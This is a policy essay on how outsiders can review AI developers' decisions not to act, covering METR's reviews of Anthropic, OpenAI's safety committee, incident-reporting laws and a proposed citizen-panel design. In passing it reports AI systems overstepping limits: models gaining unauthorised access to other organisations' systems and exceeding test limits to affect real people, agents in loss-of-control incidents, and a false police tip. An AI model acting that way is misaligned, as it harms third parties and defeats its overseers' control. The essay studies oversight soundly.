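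In May 2024, Google signed international commitments in Seoul to be open with the public about how it managed the risks of its most advanced models. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking them, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The wording of the commitments left room for argument about timing, and the letter could not compel Google to do anything. Still, the commitments were useful because outsiders knew from them what to expect and objected when they didn't get it. Without them, hardly anyone would have noticed that a document was missing.

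It isn't publicly known who at Google approved the timing or whether anyone inside argued against it, so this case is less useful than the other two for judging how the company decides. It is also milder, because Google eventually published the document.

### What the known cases cannot show

We know about these decisions because something went wrong, someone talked to a reporter, or a promised document failed to appear. If OpenAI closes a worrying account and its owner then does nothing harmful, the decision doesn't make the news. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often developers are wrong when they decide not to act.

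Suppose that a company closes *N* serious cases, that a fraction *e* of those decisions are wrong, and that outsiders learn of a fraction *d* of the wrong ones. The number of known mistakes will be about

*N* × *e* × *d*.

If the company closed 10,000 cases and we know of one mistake, then *e* × *d* is about 1 in 10,000. Its staff may be wrong once in 10,000 decisions, with every error coming to light, or once in 100 decisions, with 99% of errors staying hidden. Outsiders can't distinguish the first possibility, which would be remarkably good performance, from the second, which would need urgent attention. For OpenAI, they also don't know *N*, the number of cases closed.

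*California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 because of 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. Even with this many known cases, it is unclear how many other incidents the company handled well, or whether its competitors had fewer or hid them better. OpenAI may not know how many incidents there were. In an August letter to the company, state Attorneys General (2026) quoted a press report that OpenAI's model evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

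False alarms are also hard to see, because a user whom the police visit and quickly clear has little reason to tell a newspaper and may never learn that OpenAI reported him. When OpenAI said that its referrals were disrupting violent plots, it linked to two news reports of arrests. It chose those examples itself, so they are no more representative than the disasters its critics cite.

Knowing the outcome also distorts how we judge a single case. The flagged messages look like an obvious warning now that we know who wrote them. In June 2025, the reviewers may have been looking at hundreds of similar accounts, nearly all belonging to people who would never hurt anyone. To judge the decision fairly, someone would have to mix her messages with those from the other accounts, remove the names and ask new reviewers which accounts they would report. OpenAI could run that test, and if most of the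 new reviewers picked out her account, it would be hard to dismiss criticism of the decision as hindsight.

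## Outside checks that AI developers face now

Several outsiders now check how AI developers handle safety concerns, but few can make a developer reverse a decision not to act. Evaluators invited by a company may see a great deal but can't order it to act. American state regulators can seek fines but mostly depend on developers to report their own incidents. The European Commission has much stronger powers on paper. Meta's Oversight Board, the private body best known for overriding a technology company's inaction, reviews social media posts, not AI models.

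### Expert reviewers at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the misalignment the company knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Anthropic uses this argument to justify its decision to keep the models in use, so anyone who reviews the report is reviewing that decision.

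METR, which also helped to review the Hugging Face breach, checked that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

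This agreement offers limited reassurance about later models. If the risk is low because the models are too weak to do great harm, it will rise as they improve, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the increase.

The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the group had also interviewed staff. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a company is most likely to veto a damning review, and the public might never learn that the review existed.

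METR's earlier work shows what advice can achieve. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and too coarse to prove much, and that the company's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, which is easy for a company to do.

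A later disagreement, potentially more expensive for Anthropic, was about whether its models had crossed a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous capabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research. METR could publish that opinion, but it couldn't make Anthropic act on it.

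### Six evaluators in the office

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR much better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would work with "employee-like access" and publish its results. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish but can still require them to remove certain sensitive information.

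That exception turned out to be large. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR still had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material.

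Anthropic's reason for keeping the evidence secret is respectable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could itself be dangerous. A reviewer who could order a company to act would lose little from this secrecy, but METR's only power is publicity, and it needs the evidence to persuade people who weren't part of the review.

METR's involvement also led Anthropic to discover an incident by chance. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) but missed some. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering files for METR, and found in them a fourth incident, from January. The company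 then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic found its own mistake, without METR having to overrule anyone, because it had to put together a complete file for an outsider. This is the best-documented effect of outside review at AI companies so far, and a panel of laypeople would have produced it just as well.

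An outside tester that runs a model itself can find problems without waiting for the developer to provide a file. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August, so Anthropic could not have kept the matter quiet even if it had wanted to. The report also exposed a weakness in the institute's own method, because the institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which it no longer does by default.

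### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also points out that, by METR's own account, some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people she had lived with or dated.

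The complaint that outside evaluators lack authority is correct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, can't dismiss its supervisors. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it worked unpaid, had access to the model for ten business days, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary (METR, 2026).

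The social ties look less damaging, because METR has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Friendship could still influence which questions METR thinks to ask, and that would be harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include owning no shares in the company they evaluate, but that rule doesn't address friendship.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured, standard claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is right about the largest risks, but many decisions not to act are much easier to check. An auditor can find out without a mature science of AI whether a company published a promised document, or whether its investigators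 recommended calling the police and who overruled them.

### OpenAI's safety committee

Unlike METR, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. When OpenAI (2024) set it up, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine. Later that year, OpenAI reorganised the committee without him. The company said that its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases and that the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel with the authority to halt releases it finds unsafe.

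The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to the Foundation, the committee oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. That remit is broad enough to include the rules for police referrals as well as releases.

But the committee can only object to what it hears about, and it hears about releases from the managers who want to make them. A Japanese commission that works from the prosecutors' file has the same weakness. The briefings also cover only "major" releases. OpenAI considered the sycophantic GPT-4o update minor, so a rule of that kind gave the committee no clear role in it. Such a rule also would not have required managers to tell the committee that they had decided against calling the police about the Tumbler Ridge account.

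Nobody outside knows how the committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has declined to say whether it has ever blocked a release, citing confidentiality, according to *Who Is Zico Kolter*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since explaining why a model is dangerous may help people misuse it. But the committee could publish how many releases it reviewed, delayed and stopped each year without revealing anything about a particular model. Japan's commissions publish such totals while keeping their votes secret. Without these totals, the public can't tell whether the committee has stopped several dangerous releases or approved everything.

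In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) noted that he had once worked for OpenAI and advised the US government's AI testing centre. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were hiring officials to gain influence over policy. The foundation said that in his government role he would stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

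The worry about influence is fair, but Christiano is unusually well placed to notice what a briefing leaves out, because he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has tested other companies' models for the government.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over who sits on the board rather than over the company's decisions. According to Anthropic, the five trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors. The trust could initially choose one of five directors, and that number was to rise to two and then to three, a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders.

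The trust has used its main power, appointing board members, at least twice. It chose Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. Neither was known for work on AI safety.

If the trustees thought a release was dangerous, they could warn the board, but if the board ignored them, they would have to replace enough directors to change its mind. The threat of replacement is serious for a board that is reckless year after year, but replacing directors is too slow to stop a single release and useless when a user may attack a school. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), so those shareholders may soon include people with no interest in its safety mission.

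### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, so the board is external to Meta but not a lay body. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped it choose the other early members. It also pays for the board through a trust. Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts, as Peters, a reporter at The Verge, observed when OpenAI announced its own committee in 2024.

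A user who has reported someone else's post can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board if Meta leaves the post up. The board is relevant to AI developers because it lets an outsider challenge a company's decision not to act. Meta can also refer cases itself. A committee of board members selects a few cases that are difficult or affect many people, and a panel then reads the file and questions Meta about its reasons. The board normally has 90 days to decide and can handle urgent cases within 30 days.

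The board used both powers in its 2023 ruling on Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, who had threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video. Meta's specialists concluded that the video broke the rules but deliberately left it up as newsworthy. The board overruled them, and Meta had to remove the video. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but this recommendation was not binding, and Meta refused.

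Meta sometimes follows the Oversight Board's recommendations. In February 2024 the board upheld Meta's decision to leave up a misleadingly edited video of President Joe Biden because the video didn't break Meta's rules, but it called those rules incoherent and recommended labelling altered videos. Two months later Meta announced that it would label many more of them. The recommendation probably did more good than an order to remove one video, because it affected millions of later posts.

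The board received nearly 400,000 appeals in 2023 and issued just over 50 decisions. It overturned Meta's original decision about 90 per cent of the time. The board picks its cases and has little reason to pick easy ones that Meta got right, so this rate doesn't measure how often Meta was wrong across all posts.

Meta also did not contest many of the reversals. When the board asks about a post, the company often reviews its decision and admits a mistake, and the board records this in a short ruling. In these cases an outsider only had to ask for an explanation. OpenAI's safety staff might also change some of their decisions if they had to explain them to an outsider, and this would take very little to try.

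A mistake about a post is usually easier to correct than one about a dangerous user, because Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. The board reviews only a few important cases, which suits a company that wants guidance on its rules better than one that wants to catch individual threats. If an AI developer closed 7,000 worrying accounts and a board reviewed one of them, the board would almost certainly miss the next attacker.

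### What counts as an incident in American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power, and the stricter duties, such as publishing a safety plan, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

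The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts if it causes death or injury. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

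The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified as a catastrophe, because it had fewer than 50 victims. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face is harder to classify. If it hurt nobody and did limited damage, its classification would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much one could infer from that about future catastrophes. OpenAI would judge both questions first.

California can dispute a company's judgement, and has sued OpenAI over its loss-of-control incidents, but it has to know about an incident first. The law also lets members of the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but they seldom know of any. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so outsiders can't check the reports for omissions against what they know.

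New York's RAISE Act will impose a shorter deadline from January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. Because the clock starts only then, the short deadline does little good if a developer can take two months to decide whether an incident occurred. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

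A more promising check is Illinois's SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor doesn't have to wait for the company to call something an incident. If she may draw closed files at random, she can estimate how often the company is wrong. If she rereads 300 files and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent, because at that rate she would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. The audit will be much less useful if it covers only whether the company followed its own safety plan.

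A developer can make its plan less demanding. Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that the weaker document sets no binding rules for models used inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a company that can't foresee new risks shouldn't have to follow every detail of an old plan. But a law that enforces a company's own promises also gives its lawyers a reason to advise promising less.

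The state laws may not last. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, and that leaked in 2026, would have overridden significant parts of them. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival federal proposal in some respects and weaker in others, and was not convinced that it was better than passing no bill. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better, and pointed out that it had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular.

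### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". An incident or malfunction of an AI system counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to even one death. It also counts if it leads to serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

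A voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to make a first report of a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. These deadlines are sensible because they reflect how quickly a second incident might follow, but ten days is a long time if the system that contributed to a death is still running.

An attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge would meet Europe's severity test, but the company could still dispute whether its AI system led to the deaths. A chatbot that encouraged the attacker may have contributed to them. If it only received her messages and an employee then decided not to call the police, it is far from clear that the system led to the deaths, so the law might not cover the decision not to act.

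The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act gave the Commission these powers over general-purpose models from August 2026. No American reviewer described here has as much formal power to override a decision to continue deployment.

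All these reporting duties apply only once there is harm or something close to it. A developer that dismisses a correct warning must report any disaster that follows, but not the warning itself. California partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But a summary gives the company's conclusions and may leave out an employee's disagreement.

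### Employees who disagree

That employee can sometimes go to the authorities herself. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They must reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An employer that punishes them for reporting can be sued and may have to pay their legal costs.

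Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. The company must tell the employee every month what it has done in response, and show the reports to its officers and directors at least every quarter. This is an improvement because an engineer's warning can reach the board without going through her manager.

SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped the OpenAI employees who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account, because they feared a shooting and the law covers catastrophes with more than 50 victims. It also doesn't list newspapers or foreign police forces among the people an employee may tell. California's older whistleblower law protects people who report suspected violations of the law to the government, but apparently no law required OpenAI to tell the police, so the employees would have had no violation to report.

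European law is more generous in that its whistleblower directive now covers breaches of the AI Act. An employee who reports a breach to the authorities should normally hear within three months, or six in complicated cases, what they have done about it. If they have not taken appropriate action by then, she can go to the press and keep her protection. She can also go to the press immediately if she has reasonable grounds to think that the public is in imminent danger.

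This rule lets an employee go public if the regulator doesn't respond. It is a clever rule because officials who would like to ignore an awkward report know that it may then become public. But it covers only breaches of EU law, so it doesn't protect an employee who thinks that a legal decision will get someone killed.

### Who can start each check

| Check | Does it reach decisions not to act? | What the reviewer sees | Does the result bind? | Who can start it |
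|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, mainly continued deployment | Only an internal report for the October review; employee-like access under the new terms | No | Anthropic, by inviting METR |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, mainly releases | Briefings from company leaders | Yes, it can halt a release | The committee |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only indirectly | What the company shares with it | Only on who sits on the board | The trustees |
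| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes, posts that Meta leaves up | The case file and Meta's answers | Yes for the post, no for wider recommendations | Users or Meta |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Mainly failures to report or to follow a safety plan | Developers' reports, and audits in Illinois from 2028 | Through penalties | State authorities |
| The EU's AI Act | Yes, if there is a serious incident or systemic risk | Documents and models that the Commission demands | Yes | The Commission |

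Only Meta's Oversight Board lets an ordinary person start a review that can end in a binding order, and it is very unlikely to choose any one person's case. The parents of a child at the school in Tumbler Ridge could not have used any of the other checks, even if they had known about the account.

### When the regulator does nothing

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it could not sue the company under that law or make the attorney general do so. The attorney general is elected, so voters can punish a habit of ignoring complaints, but they are unlikely to change their vote over one coding model.

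American courts offer little help to people challenging a regulator's decision not to act. *Heckler v. Chaney*, which presumes that courts can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, applies only to federal agencies, but state judges are also generally reluctant to tell a prosecutor whom to sue. If a new federal law replaced the state ones, *Heckler* would apply directly, unless the law said that the agency "shall" investigate certain complaints. For anyone negotiating such a law, that word matters at least as much as the size of the fines.

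EU law provides a partial remedy. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate, but doesn't have to. Companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge a complaint against its developer. Members of the public can complain to national authorities, which mostly supervise AI products rather than the underlying models.

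Someone whose complaint the Commission ignores could try suing it for failure to act. She would have to show that the Commission owed her a decision, which is difficult when the decision would be addressed to the company she complained about. She would have a better chance with the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions and can ask the Commission to explain its inaction. The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to act, so this review is also advisory. But complaining is free, the complainant doesn't have to show that she was harmed, and an official has to give reasons for the inaction in writing.

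## A worked design for reviewing an AI developer's decision

A legislature could adapt Japan's two-stage procedure to let outsiders challenge an AI company's decision not to act. The example below applies it to a police referral. The case, its deadlines and its numbers are imaginary, and the example assumes the law obliges the company to obey a binding finding.

### A threat that staff disagree about

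Suppose a chatbot company's monitor flags a man who has spent four evenings describing how he would shoot people at the warehouse that fired him. He names the warehouse but gives no date, and he doesn't say whether he owns a gun. One investigator wants to refer him to the police, but her colleague thinks he is only venting. On Monday their manager sides with the colleague, bans the account and closes the file.

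The investigator's disagreement triggers the review. She recorded her recommendation on a form that went to her manager and to a review office, a small public body with its own staff. Because the manager rejected the recommendation, the company must send the office the file by Tuesday. The people at the warehouse can't apply for a review, as crime victims can in Japan, because they don't know that anyone has threatened them.

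Every file has the same contents: the man's messages, the chatbot's replies, any earlier flags or bans, and the reasons the investigators and the manager wrote down at the time. The office removes the man's name. It also appoints a lawyer to argue his side, because questioning him would alert him.

On Thursday, 11 citizens whom the office chose by lot read the file. They hear from the investigator, the manager, the man's lawyer and a threat assessment specialist from outside the company. Nine of the citizens vote for a referral, one more than required. They explain that the man named a real place and kept returning to the plan, and that nobody had checked whether he had opened a second account.

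The company now has two days to reconsider. A different manager must make the decision, and if she refuses, she must answer each of the panel's points in writing. Suppose she finds no second account and refuses because the man never mentioned a weapon. The second panel can then judge that reason, which is weak because a gun owner has no need to tell a chatbot about his gun.

Eleven different citizens meet the following Monday. If at least eight of them want a referral, the company must send the police both sides of the conversation, along with the doubts its own staff expressed. Otherwise the case ends. The panel can't order a search or an arrest. Once the police have closed the matter, the office tells the man about the referral so that he can complain if he thinks it was unjustified.

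### How likely must the harm be?

A panel should require action when

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of harm, *H* is the harm that action would avert and *C* is the cost of acting. In other words, *p* has to be greater than *C*/*H*.

Let *C* be the harm done by one police visit to someone who would never have hurt anybody. Suppose a citizens' assembly has decided that preventing a shooting is worth 200 such visits, and that a referral prevents a planned shooting half the time. *H* is then 100*C*, and the panel should refer anyone who is more than 1 per cent likely to attack. If the specialist puts the man at 3 per cent, the panel should refer him, although he is almost certainly harmless.

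*H* covers only the harm the action would prevent. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab points out that police in the Tumbler Ridge case already knew the attacker. They had answered several mental-health calls at her home and had once seized guns there, which the owner later petitioned to get back. Police would therefore have learned less from a referral than critics of OpenAI tend to assume. It could still have been valuable, because they didn't know what she had written to ChatGPT.

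The rule also explains why a company should pause a product on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs for a trial. If switching off a feature for a week costs $2 million and would avert $400 million of damage from a suspected fault, the pause is worthwhile if the probability that the fault exists is above 0.5 per cent. If there is no fault, the company can switch the feature back on and stop the losses, whereas an acquitted defendant can't get back the years he spent awaiting a verdict. A trial also comes after the harm, so it can avert only future offences. Even if trying people who were only 5 per cent likely to be guilty deterred enough crime to justify the trials, it would be unfair to the defendants.

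A pause becomes disruptive if it lasts for months or if a hospital depends on the system. The pause should therefore expire after a short time unless the reviewers find new grounds to renew it.

### Choosing which files to review

The reviewers will find few missed cases if they look at the wrong files. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company flags 10,000 accounts for possible violence and refers 100 of them to the police. Of the 9,900 it doesn't refer, four belong to people who are real threats. The panels have time to review 200 files.

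If the office picks the 200 files at random, they will contain an average of 200 × 4/9,900, or about 0.08, real threats. More than nine times out of ten they will contain none. If staff dissented in 200 of the 9,900 cases, and those 200 include two of the four missed threats, the panels could review those files instead. They would then have about 25 times as many real threats to find in the same number of files.

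The figure of one half is a guess, because no company has published how often its staff dissent or how often they turn out to be right. But even if dissent marked only one missed case in ten, choosing cases by dissent would still be about five times as good as choosing them at random.

Dissent can't reveal a threat that every employee overlooked. The office should therefore keep perhaps 20 of the 200 places for random files, which would reduce the expected number of real threats among the 200 only from 2 to about 1.8. The random files would also show whether staff had stopped dissenting when one would expect them to.

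Employees might stop dissenting if it hurt their careers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on a proposed American law called the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill would let any member of the public, and so any employee, report an incident confidentially. The bill does not protect whistleblowers, though. In a review that depends on dissent, that protection matters more than a well-designed form.

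### Withheld disclosures

If the company has kept quiet about an incident, the file should also contain its record of undisclosed incidents, including near misses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that, according to state officials, even the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting. The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses.

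The downsides of publishing a report are also different. A panel should give no weight to whether the report may embarrass the company, but it should count the risk that the details would help an attacker or expose private information. Legal exposure is harder to dismiss than embarrassment. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that a candid account of what engineers knew is valuable for preventing the next incident, but could be just as valuable to someone suing the company. GovAI suggests trying a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. This is reasonable if it protects the report itself and leaves people free to sue over the conduct using other evidence.

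Since nobody can unpublish a report, the remedy should have two steps. After the first finding, the company would report in confidence to the regulator and to other developers that might have the same fault. After the second finding, it would publish a version without the dangerous details. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Linux Foundation, a software industry body, has proposed an incident exchange with similar steps. Members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report.

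Review can't help before the company knows about the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip and had a decision to make.

### Continued deployment and the example of clinical trials

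Whether to keep a system running depends more on technical evidence, so experts should do most of the reviewing. A suitable model from medicine is the *data monitoring committee*, a team of experts who review a clinical trial's results while it is still running and recommend that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial (Hall Render, *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024). American rules require one only for certain emergency research, though many other trials have one.

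The committee often sees results that the people running the trial don't. In a trial of a ventilation technique for severe lung failure, an independent statistician twice sent the death rates to three outside experts while the trial was running. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, the investigators would learn the results only if there was strong evidence that the technique was killing patients.

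Many trials also fix their stopping rules in advance. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC*, the protocol of a bowel cancer trial, requires a halt after the first 80 patients if fewer than half of those on the new treatment have had the complete operation. It also requires a halt if serious complications exceed a set margin. An AI developer could agree before a release to pause if the rate of dangerous answers reached a certain level. Its managers would then find it harder to explain away a bad result after the release, when a pause could lose them customers.

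In the cancer trial, the committee only advises, and a steering committee makes the final decision. But if the steering committee doesn't follow the advice, it must tell the ethics committee. *Evaluating early administration of the hydroxymethylglutaryl-CoA reductase inhibitor simvastatin* describes a trial of a drug to prevent delirium in intensive care, which the ethics committee or the medicines regulator could order stopped. These two rules would work well together for AI. A developer could reject its monitoring board's advice, but its written reasons would go automatically to a regulator with the power to suspend the system. The developer could then correct the board's mistakes but couldn't hide its warnings from the regulator.

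An AI board, however, should act on much weaker evidence than a trial committee does. The committee for the *REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, which tested blood-thinning drugs after a bleed in the brain, worked under guidance that a difference of at least three standard errors might be needed to justify a halt. If the drugs made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance in about one analysis in 370. Trial committees have good reason to be this strict, because stopping too early can leave doctors unsure how to treat later patients. A developer, by contrast, can pause a model, run more tests and then resume.

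Lay people can still help set the thresholds. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, a 2026 forum post, argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk to accept and to judging afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident or handling an emergency. That is right about deployment. The warehouse case is less clear-cut because the citizens have to judge a live threat, but a specialist gives them the probability and they decide whether it justifies a police visit.

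### Speed, privacy and secrets

If a user says he will attack tonight, the company should call the police at once and leave any review for later. The panel handles only files that the company has already closed and that nobody would otherwise look at again, so even a slow review is better than none.

User privacy is a more serious concern. Up to 22 strangers could read a man's messages, and removing his name won't hide his identity if he mentions his employer and his former wife. The office can punish leaks and require members to read the file in a supervised room, but the risk will remain. Panels should therefore see only conversations that the company's staff have already read, and the review should never become an excuse to monitor more users.

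Trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse review. A file about a threatening user contains hardly any. For deployment decisions, the companies have already largely conceded that outsiders can have access. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Audrey Tang, reports that OpenAI's chief executive has promised evaluators the same employee-like access that METR now has at Anthropic.

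A file explaining how a model could help to make a biological weapon should not go to 11 people chosen by lot, because spreading such technical detail is dangerous. A few experts with security clearance should review the case instead. If citizens take part, they can work from the experts' conclusion about how much the model helps, but they will have no way to check it.

### Too many complaints and too many referrals

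Outsiders should also be able to ask for a review, because a relative or former partner may know something about a user that the company doesn't. But a campaign group could use AI to file 50,000 complaints in an afternoon. The office should therefore treat all complaints about the same decision as one case, ignore how many there are, and give priority to those that add a fact, such as that the user has just bought a rifle.

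Diab worries most about over-reporting. He argues that if the law requires companies to report violent threats, they will protect themselves by sending the police large numbers of ambiguous conversations. Reviewing decisions not to refer could have the same effect, because a manager can avoid review by referring everyone. With the numbers above, referring all 200 disputed accounts would cause 198 needless police visits to reach two dangerous people.

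The office should therefore also review a sample of referrals and publish how many led to no further action. It should not punish a company just because a panel disagreed with it. These measures would reduce the pressure to over-report but not remove it, because a shooting that follows a missed case will attract more attention than a needless visit.

Diab also doubts that an independent body would judge threats much better than the company, because that body would still have only fragments of conversation. Canadian banks report suspicious transactions to a public agency that decides what to pass on to the police, but a transaction is easier to interpret than an angry message. Diab's argument is a good reason not to expect too much from a panel, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with the company, which has the same fragments and a commercial interest in the result.

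### A company that controls the file

Clinical trials have a subtler version of the problem in the Ozawa case, where the panel's file contained a false report. According to Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* (2025), monitoring committees often receive data on a treatment's benefits only if they ask for it, and asking reveals to the sponsor that they are worried. A panel that had to request the chatbot's replies would reveal its doubts in the same way, which is one reason to fix the contents of every file in advance.

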